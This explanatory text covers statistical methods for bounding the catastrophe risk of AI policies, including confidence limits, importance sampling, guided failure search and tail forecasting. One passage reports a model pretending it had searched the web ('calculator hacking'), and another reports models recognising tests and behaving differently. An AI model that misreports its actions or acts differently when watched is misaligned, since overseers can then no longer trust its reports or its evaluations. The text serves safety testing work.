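To estimate prior-relative risk, testers draw an environment from the prior, run the policy in it once for the whole horizon, and record 1 if a catastrophe occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this record is the prior-relative risk, so the average record over many draws is an unbiased estimate.

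For a careful policy the count is often zero, which doesn't mean that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true risk is p, the chance of n runs without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

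(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 clean trials put the risk below 10%, 299 put it below 1% and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. The 95% means that a policy whose risk is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record.

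If some runs end in catastrophe, testers can use the exact binomial limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) does for reinforcement learning policies. One catastrophe in 1,000 runs raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.47%, and three raise it to 0.77%.

The number n counts environments, not runs. Suppose testers draw ten environments, run the policy 100 times in each and see no catastrophe. If environments where the policy always fails made up 20% of the prior probability, ten draws would still miss them 11% of the time. The 95% limit is therefore about 26%, the same as for one run in each environment, whereas 1,000 independent draws would give 0.3%.

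Testing many versions of a policy also weakens the limit. A policy with a 0.3% risk has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a catastrophe. If developers test 20 such versions on fresh environments and keep any that passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Testers must also recognise each catastrophe. If an automatic grader notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

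When developers can fix every kind of failure they observe, they may care more about the kinds they haven't seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure. They imagine a gambler who bets that this chance is below some threshold, winning a little after each run with nothing new and losing more after each new kind of failure. While the chance is above the threshold, the bets are unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. A gain that large is therefore evidence that the chance is below the threshold. Because the 5% bound covers all runs together, testers can check the limit after every run and stop whenever it is low enough.

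Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. The chance of a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. When they used a cheap automatic grader and checked only some of its labels, the method needed fewer reliable labels (896) but more sessions (8,943).

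### Why a clean record does not limit the worst case

Suppose a set of environments with 0.01% of the prior is fatal to the policy, and the policy is safe everywhere else. The chance that 1,000 independent draws miss the whole set is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The testers would then report an upper limit of 0.3% on the prior-relative risk. That limit is correct, since the true average is 0.01%, but the worst-case risk is 100%.

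| Prior weight of the fatal set | Chance that 1,000 draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | About 3 million |

No number of draws will find an environment that has zero weight.

If the class is a short list, testers can instead run the policy in every environment on it. If all n runs in each environment are clean, the 3/n limit applies to the worst-case risk, because those runs include n in the most dangerous environment. Limiting the worst-case risk to 0.1% over 100 environments takes about 3,000 clean runs in each, or 300,000 in total. The same limit on the average risk takes about 3,000 in total.

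Testers can't try every environment in a large or continuous class, so they need an assumption that connects the ones they test to the rest, such as a limit on how much the risk can differ between similar environments.

### Errors in the sampling distribution

The tests estimate the average risk under the distribution the testers sample. Outside experiments like the exploding bandit, this may differ from the distribution the policy will face. As with a wrong prior, a total variation distance of d between the two distributions can raise the limit by as much as d. With 3,000 clean runs and a distance of 1%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and more runs can reduce only the 0.1%.

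Testers can correct for a difference between their sampling and the prior if they know it exactly. Suppose icy ramps have 5% of the prior probability but appear in half of the test runs. Each catastrophe on ice then counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 catastrophes, and each one elsewhere counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Li and colleagues include this correction in their method, provided that the ratio of prior probability to test probability is known and has an upper limit.

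In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how large such errors can be in practice. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used an automatic grader to estimate how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Most of these forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

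The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test environment can therefore misrepresent the real service even when it starts from a real conversation.

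A policy may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records of GPT-5.2's behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from traditional evaluations but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to that for real use. If a policy faces only tests it can recognise, passing them provides little evidence about how it acts elsewhere.

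### Agents trained on a few environments

The 3/n limit requires environments that had no influence on the policy. In an early study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) showed why by training agents on a limited number of environments and counting catastrophes in new ones.

The first environments were five-by-five grids in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. In one version the agent saw the whole grid, and in the other it uncovered the grid as it moved. Even agents that performed almost optimally on 1,000 training grids did not reliably avoid the lava on unseen grids. Treating 1,000 training grids without a catastrophe as a random test would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the catastrophe risk, but that limit is invalid because training had fitted the policy to those grids.

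Two remedies reduced the number of catastrophes in the gridworld without eliminating them. One averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. The other added a "blocker", a classifier trained to recognise dangerous actions and stop the agent from taking them.

Kenton and colleagues also trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. In this game, averaging the networks did not significantly reduce catastrophes, but the networks' uncertainty helped predict a catastrophe shortly before it happened, when the agent could still have asked a person for help.

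AIhub's *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021) explains part of the difficulty by pointing out that an agent trained on finitely many environments is uncertain which new environment it faces, even if it sees the whole state. The problem therefore resembles a POMDP, and a good policy may have to gather information, remember past observations or act at random. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* trained agents on a population of environments and had them judge actions in a new one by their worst predicted outcomes. In a driving task with vehicles of different sizes, these agents adapted more safely than agents that did not use this caution. Such methods can make a policy safer, but testers still need fresh environments to measure its risk.

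### Searching for bad environments

Testers can also search for environments in which the policy fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* for a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to remain standing. The shape of the track defined the car's environment, and the initial pose defined the humanoid's.

Failures of the finished agents were too rare to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. In every round, the search drew many starting conditions and tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as a median over five agents:

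| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid agents trained for just under 300,000 episodes. Randomly testing the median agent for 300,000 episodes would still have about a 7% chance of finding no failures.

A failure found in this way gives a lower bound on worst-case risk. If the environment and policy are deterministic, a single catastrophe proves that the worst-case risk is 100%. Otherwise, testers can rerun the policy in that environment. If 20 fresh runs all end in catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that the risk there, and therefore the worst-case risk, is at least 86%. This bound doesn't depend on the environment's prior weight.

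A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the worst-case risk unless it covers the whole class. Testers can do this for a short list of small MDPs by calculating the policy's exact risk in each one, but most searches cover only part of the class. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that replayed the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. For one humanoid agent, it found no failures, although random testing did. The guided search has a similar weakness because it relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions.

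### Measuring rare failures without waiting for them

A search for failures doesn't on its own show how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that deliberately choosing prompts that cause failures changes the distribution, and that a probability of failure has meaning only under a stated distribution.

*Importance sampling* solves this problem by drawing dangerous cases more often and giving each failure less weight. Suppose the fatal set has 0.01% of the prior, and testers who suspect it draw from it 10% of the time. They will see about 100 catastrophes in 1,000 runs. Since they draw from the set 1,000 times as often as the prior would, each catastrophe counts as a thousandth of one. The estimate is then about 0.1/1,000, which matches the true risk of 0.01%.

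Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the risk to within a factor of three with 95% reliability when they used their failure predictor, and 510,000 when they tested at random. The estimate is unbiased if the testers have some chance of drawing every environment where failure is possible. But if the predictor wrongly rates a fatal environment as safe, the testers will seldom draw it, and most estimates will be too low.

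*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a model's answers to a fixed request. Altering the model's internal activations made harmful answers more likely, and reweighting the results then gave estimates of probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary tests can miss such risks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful, but over 10,000 attempts it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

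Another method, subset simulation, divides a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If 10% of prompts reach the first stage, and 10% of the prompts at each stage reach the next, the probability of reaching the fourth stage is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Subset simulation requires a score for how close a harmless answer came to the event.

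### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

If even these methods require too much testing, testers can extrapolate from cases that came close to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for queries to a language model. For each test query, testers measure the probability p, which may be tiny, of a harmful answer. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the scores of rarer queries.

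On such a line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 queries and gives the first two rows below. The base-10 logarithm of p rises from −6 to −4, so the factor is 2/3:

| Rarity of the query | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
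| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

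The method relies on two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line must stay nearly straight as far as the forecast extends, and the test set must represent deployment. To meet the second assumption, the test set must come from the same distribution as the deployment inputs and also happen to include the kinds of input that produce the highest risks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they examined.

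Their gridworld shows how the second assumption fails. Only about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps, so a test set of 96 layouts had about a 13% chance of including at least one of them, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three on average. A line fitted only to layouts without traps can't reveal the risk from traps. Test sets usually miss these layouts for the same reason that 1,000 random draws usually miss a fatal set with 0.01% of the prior probability.

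Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the agent to make the forecast more accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error in the gridworld by a factor of 14 and the worst regret on new layouts by more than two thirds. But the training needed large sets of layouts that included the rare ones, so it can't protect against a kind of trap nobody has thought to include.

Even an accurate forecast only estimates the highest risk among a stated number of draws from one distribution, so it is not a worst-case bound. If the line continued forever, the forecast would approach 100% as the number of draws grew.

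### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a test result only if the report gives:

- **Sampling distribution:** how the testers drew the environments, and how far that distribution may be from the one in deployment.
- **Number of environments:** how many independent draws they made, how long each run lasted, and whether any of the environments influenced the policy.
- **Catastrophe definition:** which histories counted, who or what labelled them, and how many catastrophes the labelling may miss.
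- **Search effort:** which methods the testers used to look for failures, how many runs they spent, and which parts of the class they left out.
- **Resulting limit:** the upper limit on prior-relative risk with its confidence level, and separately any bounds on worst-case risk. After 3,000 clean random draws and an incomplete search that found nothing, these would be "at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, under the sampling distribution" and "no upper limit below 100%".
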